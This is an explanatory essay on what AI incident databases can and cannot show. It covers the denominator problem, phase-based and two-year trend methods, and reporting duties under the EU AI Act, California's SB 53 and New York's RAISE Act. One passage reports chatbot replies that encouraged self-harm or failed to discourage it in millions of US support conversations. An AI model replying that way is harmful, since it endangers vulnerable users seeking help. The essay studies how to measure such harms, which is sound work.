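AIID had just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and its total has roughly doubled since then. Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that the rise in reports partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains why growth in reported incidents is hard to interpret. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be better at detecting or reporting failures, or twice as many people may be using the systems. Separating these possibilities requires a denominator, the number of occasions when harm could have occurred.

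Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot rise from 100 one year to 200 the next, while uses rise from 10 million to 40 million. The reporting rate falls from 10 per million uses to 5, even though the number of reports doubles.

This shows an improvement in the chatbot's safety only if people reported the same share of harms in both years. If they reported 20% of harms in the first year, as assumed in the table, there were 500 harms that year, or 50 per million uses.

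| Share reported in the second year | Harms in the second year | Harms per million uses | Change in the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 12.5 | Falls by three-quarters |
| 20% | 1,000 | 25 | Halves |
| 10% | 2,000 | 50 | None |
| 5% | 4,000 | 100 | Doubles |

All four rows are consistent with the same 200 reports and 40 million uses. The share of incidents that get reported could plausibly rise after a scandal, because journalists look for similar cases and victims recognise what happened to them. It could also fall as a harm becomes familiar and journalists stop covering it.

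Even choosing what to count as a use can be difficult. Santoro's hardest example is healthcare, where the denominator could be every output an AI system produces, every decision a clinician makes with its help, or every patient encounter in which it is active. In a hypothetical hospital, AI is active in 10,000 patient stays a year, produces 2 million outputs and informs 30,000 decisions, and 30 of those patients come to harm. That is 15 harms per million outputs, 1 per 1,000 decisions or 3 per 1,000 stays. If the hospital switched off half of the outputs because nobody read them, the rate per output would double, although the same number of patients would be harmed.

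Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate wouldn't show that AI caused the harm. He also wants rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can hide a high rate in one group.

### Estimating rates and phases

AIID is working with the research group MIT FutureTech and the non-profit Arcadia Impact to learn more from incident data. Santoro advises the project, which draws on how health agencies track epidemics with incomplete case counts. The project has produced two methods.

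Abraham and colleagues sort each type of harm into one of six phases:

1. no recorded cases;
2. rare;
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls;
4. persistently common ("endemic"), without effective controls;
5. endemic, but under some control;
6. rare because controls are working.

The analysis first corrects the counts for late reporting. Reports of driverless-car incidents arrived an average of 170 days after the event, so without a correction the latest months would always look safer than they were. The analysis then divides the counts by a measure of use and adjusts for public attention using Google search data.

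The method depends on an accurate measure of use. Nobody knows how many deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people) exist, so Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of stars that eight deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the program. The measure also leaves out commercial apps.

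Abraham and colleagues found a lasting rise in deepfake incidents from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Under their own rules, the period since then belongs in phase 5, but they put it in phase 4 because they saw no evidence that any outside measure had reduced the underlying risk. They argue that experts should make the final decision, which may well be better than following a formula. But phases 4 and 5 call for different policies, and here the choice between them was based on judgement rather than the incident data.

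Mengesha and colleagues developed a simpler method that compares two years. Analysts estimate how many harms occurred and how many people or conversations were exposed to the risk, then check whether exposure and harm per exposure rose or fell. For chatbots and self-harm in the US, the exposures were conversations in which users sought support, and the harms were replies that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

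| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

They call this trend "mitigating" because the risk per conversation fell even though the number of harmful replies grew. After allowing for uncertainty, they give this label a probability of 59%, with a 32% chance that the data can't support any label and a 10% chance that the risk per conversation was rising.

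The incident databases contributed almost nothing to this result. The estimates come mainly from OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models reply well. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to every company's chatbots, so the fall from 60% to 33% largely reflects OpenAI's own account of its improvements. The estimates also count a bad reply as the harm, so they don't show whether fewer people hurt themselves.

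For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the evidence was too weak to support any label. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and most failed attacks go unreported.

### What the law makes reportable

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which are classed as carrying "systemic risk".

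| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline as enacted | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, to national authorities | Serious incidents, such as a death or major damage to property | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally August 2026, since postponed |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
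| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report incidents applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so in practice it has probably been postponed too. Santoro wrote in April 2026, before the Omnibus took effect, that the reporting rules would apply from that August.

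Even once all these laws are in effect, they will cover only a small part of the harm. They probably wouldn't require anyone to report the hypothetical chatbot's 100 frauds of $2,000 each. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to only a handful of developers. The EU's two kinds of report go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and neither state law requires companies to make their reports public. The laws may therefore add little to what outside researchers can count.

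None of these reporting duties appears to require companies to say how much people use their systems, so a regulator could know about every reportable incident and still be unable to calculate an incident rate. The EU also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

A law can require companies to report both incidents and usage, as California's rules for testing driverless cars do. Companies must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, with penalties if they don't. AI developers could report similar figures with little extra work, since many already count usage to bill customers. An annual count of conversations or agent sessions for each product would be a crude denominator, but much better than none.

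### What counts can do without a denominator

Like threat reports, a few well-documented incidents can give a developer reason to act before anyone knows how common a harm is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats and discovering new risks, which need only a good description of what went wrong. It also lists evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurers, which need a rate, or at least a comparison in which usage and reporting stayed about the same.

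A sudden increase in one kind of report is also a good reason to investigate. In Bevan and Hood's terms, an incident count is a "tin opener", which prompts questions, rather than a "dial", which gives a precise measurement. Booth reports that incidents in AIID involving malicious use of AI, particularly scams and disinformation, grew eightfold from 2022 to 2025. A language model classified the incidents, and nobody has yet systematically checked its accuracy, so the figure is only approximate. An investigator would first remove duplicates, then check whether press coverage or usage had grown by a similar amount, and then read the cases to see whether the scammers were using a new method.

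Reading the cases may be more useful than counting them. Abraham and colleagues tried this with the driverless-car incidents and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's departure after the pedestrian accident of 2023. The statistical analysis of AIID's counts had missed Cruise's departure. But the researchers already knew the industry's history, so this doesn't show that experts could spot such changes as they happen.

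Counts can also show the minimum number of times a harm has happened. If AIID has six separate, confirmed cases of a harm, it has happened at least six times. But editors have to confirm the cases and remove duplicates first, as the drop from 77 entries to three individual cases in AIM shows. A count of zero is much less informative, because the harm may never have happened, or it may happen to people whom journalists rarely write about.
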